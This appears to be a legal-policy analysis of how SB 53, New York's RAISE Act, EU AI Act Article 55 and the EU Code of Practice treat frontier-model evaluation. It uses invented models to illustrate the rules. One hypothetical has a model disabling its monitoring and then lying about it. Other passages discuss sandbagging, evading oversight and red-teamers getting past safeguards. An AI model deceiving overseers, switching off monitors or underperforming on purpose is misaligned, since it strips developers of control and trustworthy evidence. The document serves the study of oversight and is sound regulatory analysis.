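No text treats political strategy, long-horizon planning or situational awareness as a separate danger. The Code comes nearest, since its signatories must analyse the sources of each risk, and its appendix on sources covers long-horizon planning and a model's ability to know that it is under evaluation. None of the texts clearly covers political strategy. One likely reason is that these are abilities a model would use to cause harm, not harms in themselves. Planning a long attack takes the same skill as planning a long software project, and customers pay for that skill.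 Shevlane and colleagues distinguished offensive abilities from those, such as situational awareness, that would chiefly help a misaligned model escape oversight. They also expected the worst scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities at once. A law that lists harms can cover such combinations without naming each capability, but it does not require developers to test for each one.

### How much harm counts

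The American state texts define a catastrophe by numbers, and they set the numbers far lower than the 2023 proposal did.

| Text | Deaths and injuries | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues (2023) | Tens of thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million |
| RAISE Act, original (replaced) | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
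| SB 53 and final RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |

The state laws' threshold of fifty people is at most a two-hundredth of "tens of thousands", and it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. A single airliner crash can exceed it. The financial threshold is at most a hundredth of the one in the 2023 paper, although it excludes some losses. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage to property.

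These laws are broader than the 2023 proposal because their thresholds are lower, but narrower because they cover only a closed list of causes. A model that helped cause 60 deaths through a chemical weapon would meet SB 53's definition but fall far short of an "extreme risk". Shevlane and colleagues counted severe political disruption as well as deaths, so a model that brought about a war between two states through disinformation would be an extreme risk under their definition. SB 53 would cover that harm only if it came about by one of the law's three listed routes.

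SB 53 also requires the harm to arise from "a single incident", a condition that neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act applied to its whole definition. None of these thresholds requires anyone to have died. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm on that scale, so the thresholds determine which possibilities a large developer's framework has to address.

The EU texts contain no such figures. Signatories to the Code interpret its list of risks by considering the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This leaves more to judgement, because neither a company nor a regulator can point to a number to settle whether a danger is large enough to matter.

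### What became of alignment evaluation

The other half of the 2023 proposal was alignment evaluation, which tests what a model tends to do. Anderljung and colleagues shared this concern, warning that a model with both "the ability and the propensity" to deceive its users could be extremely hard to control.

This half survives most clearly in the EU Code. Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model, is on the fixed list, so signatories cannot leave it out. For each risk they identify, they must write scenarios, gather evidence, run model evaluations, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. The Code also uses the 2023 proposal's vocabulary. If a model's "capabilities and/or propensities" change materially, or are likely to, and the company has reason to think that this undermines its framework, it must reassess the framework without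 waiting for the yearly review. The Code's rules on method cover how evaluators should test for propensities. For providers that do not sign the Code, only the general wording of the Act and its recitals applies here.

The federal order put less emphasis on alignment. Its example about evading control describes what a model makes possible, not what it tends to do. But its definition of red-teaming included the search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", so companies may have had to report results about a model's tendencies.

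SB 53 covers misbehaviour by a model in three places. It includes evading control among the routes to catastrophic risk. It requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer manages the risks of internal use, including a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Its critical safety incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. For the thresholds that a developer sets and assesses in advance, the statute mentions only "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A developer may also test for tendencies, but the law does not require it to set a threshold for them.

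New York initially came a little closer to requiring a test. The original RAISE Act, in AGORA's copy, required a large developer to describe in detail how it would test whether a model could "evade the control of its large developer or user" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. This covered only what the model was able to do. The final version drops the requirement, and New York now has the same three provisions on misbehaviour as California.

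The Assembly committee's analysis gives the only documented explanation for how SB 53 handles this. The amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns. They merged "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. The committee called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. SB 53 lacks alignment tests partly because a transparency law of this kind does not list tests for anything.

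That does not explain why misbehaviour still appears as an incident or a harm. The likely reason, though this is an inference, is that a court or a state office can establish that a model escaped control and that people were injured. To establish that a model *tends* to escape control, it would need an agreed test, which is hard to build. Writing such a test into a statute would also invite the objection that it was vague. Governor Hochul's memorandum on the original RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), had already criticised the bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity", though it did not single out the evasion test.

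The EU included alignment despite facing the same scientific problem. The Code describes the best ways of making these models safe as still "an evolving challenge" and commits its signatories to methods that are at least state of the art, whatever those turn out to be. Such an open-ended commitment works in a code that a regulator interprets and experts can revise, but it would be harder to defend in a state statute whose penalties depend on whether a company complied.

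### A model that deceives its developer only in a test

Suppose the developer of Birch, the larger of the two invented models, tests it before release by giving it a long task under monitoring and deliberately leaving a way to switch the monitoring off. Birch switches it off and later denies having done so. Nobody is harmed, and the developer has the kind of evidence that alignment evaluations are meant to find.

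Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, this is not a critical safety incident, because the clause on deception applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If Birch had falsified a monitoring log during an ordinary coding test, the exception for such evaluations would not apply on a plain reading. The developer would have to ask whether the deception was aimed at its controls or monitoring and whether it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

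The result of the trap could still become public another way. If the company is a large developer and ran the test as part of an assessment under its framework, it must publish a summary of the results when it releases Birch. If its revenue were $200 million, it would have no framework and no duty to publish a summary.

The texts that never took effect, or no longer apply, would have treated Birch differently:

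- *Executive Order 14110.* The test was a form of red-teaming, so the company would have had to report the result to the federal government even though nothing had gone wrong outside the laboratory.
- *SB 1047.* A safety incident had to be one that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm. A controlled test reveals a risk without adding to it, so the developer could have argued that it had nothing to report.
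- *The original RAISE Act.* An incident needed only to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk", and the law contained no exception for evaluations. Birch had also acted on its own, without a user's request. Of the state texts, this one would most probably have required a report.

Under the EU Code, the developer must weigh the test result as evidence about loss of control before it places Birch on the market, even if the result does not count as an incident. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again.

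There is a good argument for California's exception. Developers who look hardest for deception will find the most, and having to report every instance their tests elicit would give them a reason to look less. But the exception removes the cases that developers are most likely to notice. If a model successfully deceives its developer outside a test, the developer does not know there is anything to report. The law therefore relies on the deception being clumsy enough to notice, or on someone discovering it later.

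### A model that harms many people slightly

Suppose Birch is released as a personal assistant, and a flaw in its advice costs 40 million users $50 each. The total loss is $2 billion, twice SB 53's financial threshold. This would still not be a catastrophic risk under that law, because bad advice is not one of the three routes to harm that it lists.

The answer changes if Birch, acting without supervision, tricks those users into paying the money to a third party. This would be theft by false pretense, and the question would be whether 40 million small thefts are "a single incident". The statute does not define the term, so they could be regarded as one campaign or as 40 million separate events. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act had no such condition for autonomous crimes, so the losses could have been added up under either. If the harm were to health, such as a little lost sleep for each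 user, no American definition would cover it at any scale, because SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act count only deaths and serious injuries, and SB 1047 required mass casualties.

The EU texts can cover this kind of harm. Systemic risk includes effects on society as a whole, and the Code's fixed list includes harmful manipulation, so a model that slightly shifts the opinions of millions of people must at least be assessed. The signatory judges whether a small effect on each person is severe enough, subject to the AI Office's review.

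On this point the American laws are closer to the 2023 proposal. Shevlane and colleagues counted a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse as an extreme risk, but they wanted harms that were very large relative to how widely a model was used. A loss of $50 per user doesn't meet that standard. They also set aside risks that depend mainly on how a model interacts with wider social and economic forces, because evaluating the model reveals little about them. A tester who reads a few thousand of Birch's conversations may find nothing worth reporting. The losses would show up only in data from millions of users after release, so for such harms the Code's requirement to monitor a model on the market matters more than any test beforehand.

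## The duty to evaluate in the EU AI Act

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models. The clause came out of a dispute over whether general-purpose models should have binding rules at all. Parliament, the member states' governments and the Commission each wanted something different, and successive drafts changed which companies the duty applied to.

### From no rules to two tiers

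The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI by its use and placed heavy duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment. It contained no rules for general-purpose models, according to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. In the Council, the member states' governments first tried to extend the existing rules to cover them. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) describes a proposal from the Council's Czech presidency that would have applied all the high-risk duties to high-risk general-purpose AI.

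Article 28b of the text that the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 regulated the model itself. It covered every provider of a "foundation model", large or small, including those that released their models under open-source licences. Before a model went on the market, its provider had to show through design, testing and analysis that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The model also had to reach "appropriate levels" of qualities including safety, cybersecurity and corrigibility (how readily people can correct or stop a system). The provider would assess these by methods "such as model evaluation with the involvement of independent experts".

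This duty probably did not come from the 2023 evaluation proposals. *Compromise Proposal on GPAI* (2023), a draft from April, already called for extensive testing of models for unforeseen vulnerabilities, "including by competent evaluators". Two parliamentary committees agreed their final text, with its new duties for foundation models, on 11 May (Drake, Peets and Topol, 2023). Both steps came before either of the evaluation papers appeared. The risks in Article 28b are also those of European fundamental-rights law, and the article names no dangerous capability.

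Companies then pressed for changes. In September, Microsoft (2023) asked the negotiators to reconsider the "mandatory" involvement of independent experts, although Article 28b gave it only as an example of an appropriate method. It also wanted to replace "reasonably foreseeable risks" with "identified risks". The duty would then not have covered risks that nobody had found, which would have given companies a reason to look less. Google (2023) cautioned against a framework with many tiers and questioned whether a model's size is a good guide to its risk.

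The negotiations were nevertheless moving toward tiers. The think tank Bruegel had argued in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* that applying every duty to every provider was unnecessary and would entrench the leading firms. TIME reported, citing a Parliament official, that the Commission had proposed a two-tier compromise. In early November Spain, which then held the Council presidency, put forward a version with testing in the upper tier. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission would have had to use adversarial evaluations of "high-impact" models, carried out by internal or qualified external red teams.

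Later that month France, Germany and Italy, the three largest member states, rejected the approach in an informal negotiating paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in the applications of AI and not in the technology. They opposed "un-tested norms" and any second tier, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to produce a model card describing what a model can do and where it fails, which might include the results of red-teaming. Sanctions could follow only after an observation period, if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the breaches. In substance this was a duty to publish, two years before California adopted one, though the two are unconnected.

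Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, replied on 1 December that a comprehensive AI law could not ignore the models that the rest of AI depends on. It pointed out that civil society groups with very different outlooks wanted binding requirements.

By then the Spanish presidency had circulated another compromise, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 28 November. Its covering note describes the obligations as "very limited". The draft let providers show compliance through codes of practice. The Franco-German-Italian paper probably contributed to this part, since the presidency wrote that it had considered the governments' most recent feedback. But the draft kept two tiers, and providers outside a code still had to prove by other means that they complied.

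*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) gives 8 December as the date of the political agreement. The duty to evaluate changed considerably between the November draft and the final law.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Council presidency, 28 November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must evaluate | All providers of foundation models | All providers of general-purpose models | Only providers of models with systemic risk |
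| Adversarial testing | Not named | Described in the documentation "where applicable" | Required |
| Outside testers | Independent experts, as an example | External testing mentioned in an annex | "As appropriate", in a recital |
| Training compute that triggers the upper tier | No upper tier | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Ways to show compliance | Not through a code | Approved code, or other adequate means | Code until a harmonised standard exists, or other adequate means |

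The negotiators released most providers from the duty to evaluate and made it stricter for the rest. They also lowered the threshold tenfold so that more models would reach the upper tier. The November draft's threshold of 10^26 matches the one in the US executive order from a month earlier, though the draft gives no source for it.

### The four duties in Article 55(1)

Clause (a), as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), requires the provider to evaluate its model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The November draft had the same wording on protocols and tools but did not include the adversarial testing requirement.

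This clause matches the 2023 proposal more closely than any other, because it makes evaluation compulsory for the most capable models. There is little evidence, however, that the clause came from the proposal. The science-policy organisation Riesgos Catastróficos Globales did put the proposal to the negotiators in October 2023. Its *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023) cites both Shevlane and colleagues and Anderljung and colleagues, and asks for evaluations of dangerous capabilities and of alignment. It also proposes changing Parliament's wording from evaluation "with the involvement of independent experts" to evaluation "conducted by independent experts". Article 55 adopted neither the two kinds of evaluation nor the requirement that independent experts conduct them.

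Anderljung and colleagues and Article 55 both call for "standardised protocols", but they use the phrase differently. The protocols in Article 55 concern only how to run the tests, while those Anderljung and colleagues wanted determine how a developer may deploy a model once it has assessed the risk.

Clause (b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, that may stem from the development, placing on the market or use of the model. The November draft did not mention development. The final version also covers risks that arise while the company is still building the model.

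Documentary evidence suggests that the wording of clause (b) did not come from the 2023 papers. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the compromise drew on Parliament's text, the Council's structure and elements of two earlier EU laws on digital markets and services. One of these, the Digital Services Act, obliges very large online platforms to assess and mitigate systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning and use of their services. The recitals of the November draft describe that obligation in nearly the same terms as clause (b). Anderljung and colleagues' standards also involve assessing a risk and then reducing it, but this procedure is common to most safety regulation.

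Clause (c) requires the provider to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. Anderljung and colleagues had asked developers to keep watching for new information after release, and the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act already defined a "serious incident" for AI systems. In October 2023, Bas complained that no version of the Act took sufficient account of what model providers should do after release, and gave incident reporting as an example. The clause appeared in the following month's draft, which may be a coincidence.

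*Cybersecurity.* Clause (d) requires adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure, which covers the model theft that worried Shevlane and colleagues. They also wanted developers to protect other systems from the model, but a provider would have to derive that duty from clause (b), which requires it to mitigate risks. Parliament's Article 28b also mentioned cybersecurity, so clause (d) had a more direct source than a research paper.

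### Who tests, and what the provider writes down

Recital 114 adds detail to Article 55 without adding duties. In the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it opens by extending the obligations to models embedded in a larger system or product. Under the recital, providers should evaluate models, in particular before first putting them on the market, and conduct adversarial testing through internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. They should also assess risks continuously throughout the model's life. A provider can therefore comply with the letter of Article 55 using only its own staff as red-teamers, although Shevlane and colleagues wanted outside researchers and auditors to test models as well.

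The documentation rules are more specific. In Annex XI the European Union (2024) requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to describe:

- its evaluation strategies and their results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations;
- where applicable, its measures for internal or external adversarial testing and for adapting the model, including alignment and fine-tuning;
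- where applicable, the system architecture, showing how the software components fit together.

All three items come almost unchanged from the November draft, which applied them to every general-purpose model. This probably explains why the second item still says "where applicable". The qualifier made sense when no provider had to carry out adversarial testing, but Article 55 now requires it of the providers these items cover. The qualifier should not excuse a provider from testing, because an annex about documents cannot cancel a duty in the Article.

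The first item allows the provider to use available public evaluation protocols or "other evaluation methodologies". A company may therefore build its own tests, as long as it explains them. This option matters because a developer may have good reason to keep tests for dangerous capabilities secret, such as a test of whether a model can help with weapons. The Annex requires a detailed description, but it does not specify how much detail an outsider would need to judge whether a test was any good.

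### The 2026 Omnibus

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the regulation's main changes as a delay for the high-risk duties, a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and simpler documentation for smaller companies. None of these changes the duty to evaluate.

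The regulation's first sixteen recitals explain many of its amendments but do not mention any change to the duties of general-purpose model providers. This is indirect evidence that those duties are unchanged, because an article can amend a provision that the recitals don't mention. Anyone relying on the 2024 wording of Articles 51 to 56 or Annex XI should compare it with the current text. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks up the changes.

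According to Recital 13, the ban on child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate red-teaming and evaluation to check whether a system complies with the ban. Without this allowance, a tester who tried to provoke the forbidden output might have broken the ban.

### What a provider still has to guess

Suppose the maker of Alder, the smaller of the two invented models, has only Article 55 as guidance. It tests Alder on a public set of virology questions, pays a team to spend a week trying to get past Alder's safeguards, and documents everything. Alder answers the questions as well as a specialist, and the team gets past the safeguards twice.

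Clause (a) requires evaluation aimed at systemic risks, but it does not name the risks or specify which abilities to measure. The company therefore cannot tell from the clause whether these were the right tests or whether a week was enough. The "state of the art" standard rises as the science advances. Parliament's text defined the term by reference to the "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience", but the final Act does not define it. "Standardised" and "state of the art" can also conflict, since the best test for a newly discovered danger may be one that a single laboratory devised last month.

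The company also has to work out when to repeat the tests. Recital 114 mentions evaluation before release and continuous assessment afterwards, but gives no interval. The Article sets no passing mark. Alder's worrying results do not breach clause (a), which requires only that the company evaluate properly. Clause (b) requires the company to mitigate the risk, but sets no limit on how much may remain when it sells the model.

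The Act provides two instruments to fill these gaps, codes of practice and harmonised standards. Under Article 55(2), in the version published by the Future of Life Institute, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Harmonised standards are technical standards that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the duties it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The November draft would have extended this presumption to approved codes, so the final Act gives the Code of Practice less legal weight than the presidency had planned. A provider that uses neither must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance.

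### Principles or detailed rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defends this general approach to regulation. The chapter contrasts principles, such as requiring frontier systems to be safe and secure, with rules, such as requiring developers to evaluate for dangerous capabilities by following a specified protocol. Rules give companies certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. Article 55(1)(a) falls between the two because it requires evaluation without specifying a protocol.

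The chapter recommends that lawmakers begin mostly with principles and move towards rules over time. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise but can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with the uncertainty that principles create. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions may reasonably prefer more rules.

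They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they attach two conditions: regulators and third parties must closely oversee how developers apply the principles, and governments must urgently build up regulators' capacity. The Act fits the recommendation on principles better than the condition on third parties, since Article 55 lets a provider do all its testing in-house. The Act does allow for firmer rules, because a harmonised standard can replace the Code. The chapter appeared after the Act had passed, so it cannot have influenced Article 55, though Anderljung, one of its authors, also helped to draft the Code.

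The main objection is that the legislature left the substance of the duty to a later, less binding text. Bruegel had made a similar complaint about Parliament's draft. It welcomed the draft's duties but found them so lacking in detail that they would rely heavily on standards, benchmarks and Commission guidelines. Article 55 is even shorter than those provisions. Industry raised a related concern. Hub France IA (2024), a French AI association, found a plan for external red-teaming by "vetted" testers not clear enough and asked for transparent standards, so that all companies would face the same requirements.

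The objection has proved partly right. The Code appeared 23 days before the duties began to apply, so for most of the year after the Act entered into force, providers knew they would have to evaluate their models but had no final guidance on how. The standards for the Act's high-risk rules were later still. The Omnibus attributes a heavier compliance burden than expected partly to this delay, and the EU postponed the high-risk duties.

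The criticism that this approach is soft is less convincing. A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by Article 55 and must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Under the Franco-German-Italian plan, by contrast, the code would have been the only regulation.

The argument for principles is strongest for testing methods. Experts will keep finding better ways to test a model, and a statute that fixed the protocols of 2024 would by now require obsolete ones. The argument is weaker for deciding how much risk is acceptable. How much risk of mass death a company may impose on the public is partly a question of values, and neither a regulator's lack of technical expertise nor the speed of research is a reason for a legislature to leave that question to others. Yet a workable limit is hard to write. Bas had suggested that providers reduce the overall residual risk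 to a level "reasonably judged to be acceptable", which would have put a limit into the law without specifying who would judge or by what measure.

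## How evaluations must be done under the EU Code of Practice

A provider that has only Article 55 to go by must guess which tests to run, how thorough to make them and when to repeat them. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies much of this in ten commitments and four appendices. CSET called the chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test frontier models. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a provider complies with the AI Act.

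### Where evaluation enters the procedure

Each signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will assess and limit systemic risk. In it, the signatory must name "trigger points" for running lighter tests, such as a date, an amount of training compute or a widening of access. These tests can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's full quality rules. The signatory also defines the risk levels against which it will judge its results, and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached.

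Before a model goes on the market, the signatory carries out a full assessment.

1. *Identifying the risks.* The company takes the four risks on the fixed list, adds any others it finds, and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm. Earlier evaluations of the model, or of similar ones, are part of the evidence.
2. *Analysing each risk.* The company gathers information that does not depend on the model, for example from incident databases, expert interviews and the abilities of competing models, and uses it to design its evaluations. It runs the evaluations, traces the paths by which harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a word ("moderate"), a position in a matrix or a range of numbers.
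3. *Deciding whether the risk is acceptable.* The company compares the findings with its risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. Tiers are compulsory for the four fixed risks, while other criteria are allowed for the rest if tiers do not suit them.
4. *Reporting.* The company sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on the tests, their results and its reasons for going ahead.

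The comparison in the third step must include a safety margin, because evaluators may have missed an ability, the model may improve after the assessment, and users may get past its safeguards. If a risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it before proceeding.

The company writes the tiers and must justify them to the AI Office, but the Code does not limit how capable a model may be or how much risk may remain. The quality of the evaluations therefore matters a great deal, because a tier defined by a measurement offers little protection if the measurement is poor.

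### What counts as a proper evaluation

Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as use certain tools) and effects. Its examples include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. Other examples are model organisms, which researchers train to have a harmful trait so that they can study it, and stand-in tests for classified material. Signatories must also include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

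The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best. A signatory therefore cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use it too.

Appendix 3 sets out the quality rules for the full assessment.

**Scientific rigour.** Evaluations need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself. Evaluators can show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and checks that the test questions were not in the training data. External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. To support this, evaluators might document how the test environment differs from the real one.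 Reproducibility means that others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do. Signatories must use techniques that minimise the risk that evaluators miss an ability or that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). The Code's examples include more computation when the model runs, better prompts, fine-tuning, and scaffolding, which is software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and try again. At a minimum, evaluators must match the skill of the people who misuse the model in the risk scenario and give the model the tools it would have in ordinary use. If the scenario involves criminals who can fine-tune a model, the evaluators must fine-tune it too.

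Signatories must account for the computation a model uses when it runs, which the compute threshold does not count. This duty applies only to models that the Act already covers.

A company may argue that a dangerously capable model is acceptable because its safeguards work. The more the argument depends on a safeguard, the more widely and deeply the company must test it, including against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and fine-tuning that removes those restrictions. The company considers whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got past it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change.

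**Staff.** The testing team needs both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code accepts any of these as an indication of competence:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

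**Access, time and computing power.** The evaluation team must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It also needs information such as past results and the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The computing budget must allow long, parallel and repeated runs, and engineers must have time to look for software bugs or refusals that make the model seem weaker than it is.

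Signatories must normally have qualified independent external evaluators test the model as well.

These rules are much more specific than Article 55, but most still rely on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", so the AI Office needs staff who can tell good testing from bad. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had recruited leading technical experts even though it has no regulation to enforce.

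The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported practice with the elicitation rule. The reported practices include flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and counting a CBRN task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Outsiders can use such details to judge how hard a company tried to elicit a model's capabilities, which they cannot judge from a score alone.

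### The Model Report and the Code's numbers

The AI Office learns how a signatory tested its model mainly through the Safety and Security Model Report. The report must contain every evaluation result relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with the tasks, scoring, elicitation methods and, where applicable, a comparison with human performance. It also compares the risk that remains with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. The signatory explains why it considers the risks acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer be acceptable.

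Signatories must provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any run that materially affects the understanding of the risk. The AI Office can request more. Regulators can then check whether a model that failed a task lacked the ability or refused.

The numbers in the rules on frameworks, evaluations and reports are these:

| Subject | Number |
|---|---|
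| Approving the Framework | At most 4 weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and at least 2 weeks before release on the market |
| Giving the AI Office the Framework or an update | Within 5 business days of approval |
| Reviewing the Framework | At least every 12 months after release, looking 12 months ahead |
| Time for an evaluation | At least 20 business days, as an example |
| Relevant work experience of evaluators | 3 years, as one of several indications |
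| Search for external evaluators | A public call of 20 business days, as an example |
| Random samples in the Model Report | At least 5 for each relevant evaluation |
| Plans for developing the model further | The next 6 months |
| Delivering the Model Report | By release on the market; up to 15 business days later if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
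| Delivering an updated report | Within 5 business days of approval |
| Regular updates for a company's most capable models | At least every 6 months |
| Keeping documentation | At least 10 years after release |

Most of these are deadlines for documents. Only the 20 business days and the three years concern how well a company tests, and neither is a strict minimum.

A company does not need to provide the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail in their reports. Signatories publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, so most of the evidence goes to the regulator rather than the public.

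### Relief for models no more dangerous than an earlier one

The Code eases some duties for a "similarly safe or safer model", because a company that releases a slightly cheaper version of an existing model would learn little by repeating every evaluation. The company compares the new model with a "safe reference model" separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for the eased duties on biological weapons but not on cyber offence.

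To serve as a reference, a model must have passed the full assessment, with its report in the AI Office's hands, or have been on the market before the Code's publication. The company must know enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then qualifies if:

- the company foresees no materially different risk scenario;
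- the model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on lightweight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk (the company may disregard small increases that do not materially raise the risk);
- there are no known differences that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

If a model qualifies for a given risk, the company does not have to use external evaluators for that risk or give independent researchers free access to the model after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company also does not have to provide six-monthly updates. It must still run its own evaluations. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do everything it had skipped.

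The alternative for older models is the weak point, because a model released before 10 July 2025 can be a reference without ever having been assessed under the Code. Its record in use is some evidence of safety, but its users had only the tools and methods of the time. The older model and the new one could share an ability that nobody had yet learned to elicit, and lightweight benchmarks could miss it in both.

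### A cyber-offence evaluation from scenario to report

Suppose the maker of Birch, the larger of the two invented models, has signed the Code and plans to sell access online. All figures in this example are invented.

The company's Framework has three tiers for cyber offence. A model reaches the first if it solves isolated hacking exercises, the second if it breaks into a simulated office network without human help, and the third if it does the same to a simulated, well-defended control network for a power grid. The company treats the second or third tier as reached once a model succeeds in 5% of runs. It chose a low figure as a safety margin, in case its evaluators fail to bring out Birch's full ability.

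In this scenario, a criminal gang rents access to Birch and uses it to find a way into an electricity company. To decide how much computing power the evaluators should give Birch, its developer needs to estimate the gang's resources. The Code gives no figures for people who misuse a model, but it describes the outsiders who might try to steal one. They have the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals, working for several months with up to €1 million. The developer uses this description for the gang.

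Some public hacking exercises are in Birch's training data, so the evaluators build new networks. In the first test, Birch fails all 20 runs against the office network. Transcripts show that it refused to take part in six runs and that the scaffolding crashed in five. Even 20 clean failures would have proved little, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of failing 20 independent runs.

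In the second test, the evaluators switch to a version without safeguards, fine-tune it on hacking tasks, improve its tools and give it more computation. Over 100 runs against each network, Birch breaks into the office network eight times and never into the grid. It has therefore reached the second tier. The evidence that it has not reached the third is fairly strong, since a model with a 5% success rate would fail 100 independent runs with a probability of only 0.6%. At an 8% success rate, a gang that can make 20 independent attempts on the office network without alerting anyone would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.92^20, or about 81%.

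*Safeguards.* The company's case for release now depends on the safeguards, so it must test them thoroughly. Red-teamers try to get the commercial version, which refuses such requests and is monitored, to carry out the attack. They succeed, and the company closes the gap. In the next round they get help with separate steps but never a complete attack. The company rates the remaining risk as low in probability but high in impact, and judges it acceptable under its Framework.

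*Report.* Birch's maker sends the AI Office the results for both versions, including the failed first test, which shows how much elicitation mattered. It adds five random runs from each evaluation. With eight successes in 100 runs, the five from the office network evaluation would include no success about 65% of the time, so the company must also include successful runs that materially help in understanding the results. It names conditions that would undermine its conclusion, such as a new jailbreak or giving Birch additional tools, and must update the report if one occurs.

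A real company would need a much longer document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) offers sample wording for one. METR, which tests AI models and grew out of the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, cautions that the example does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

### From percentages to general standards

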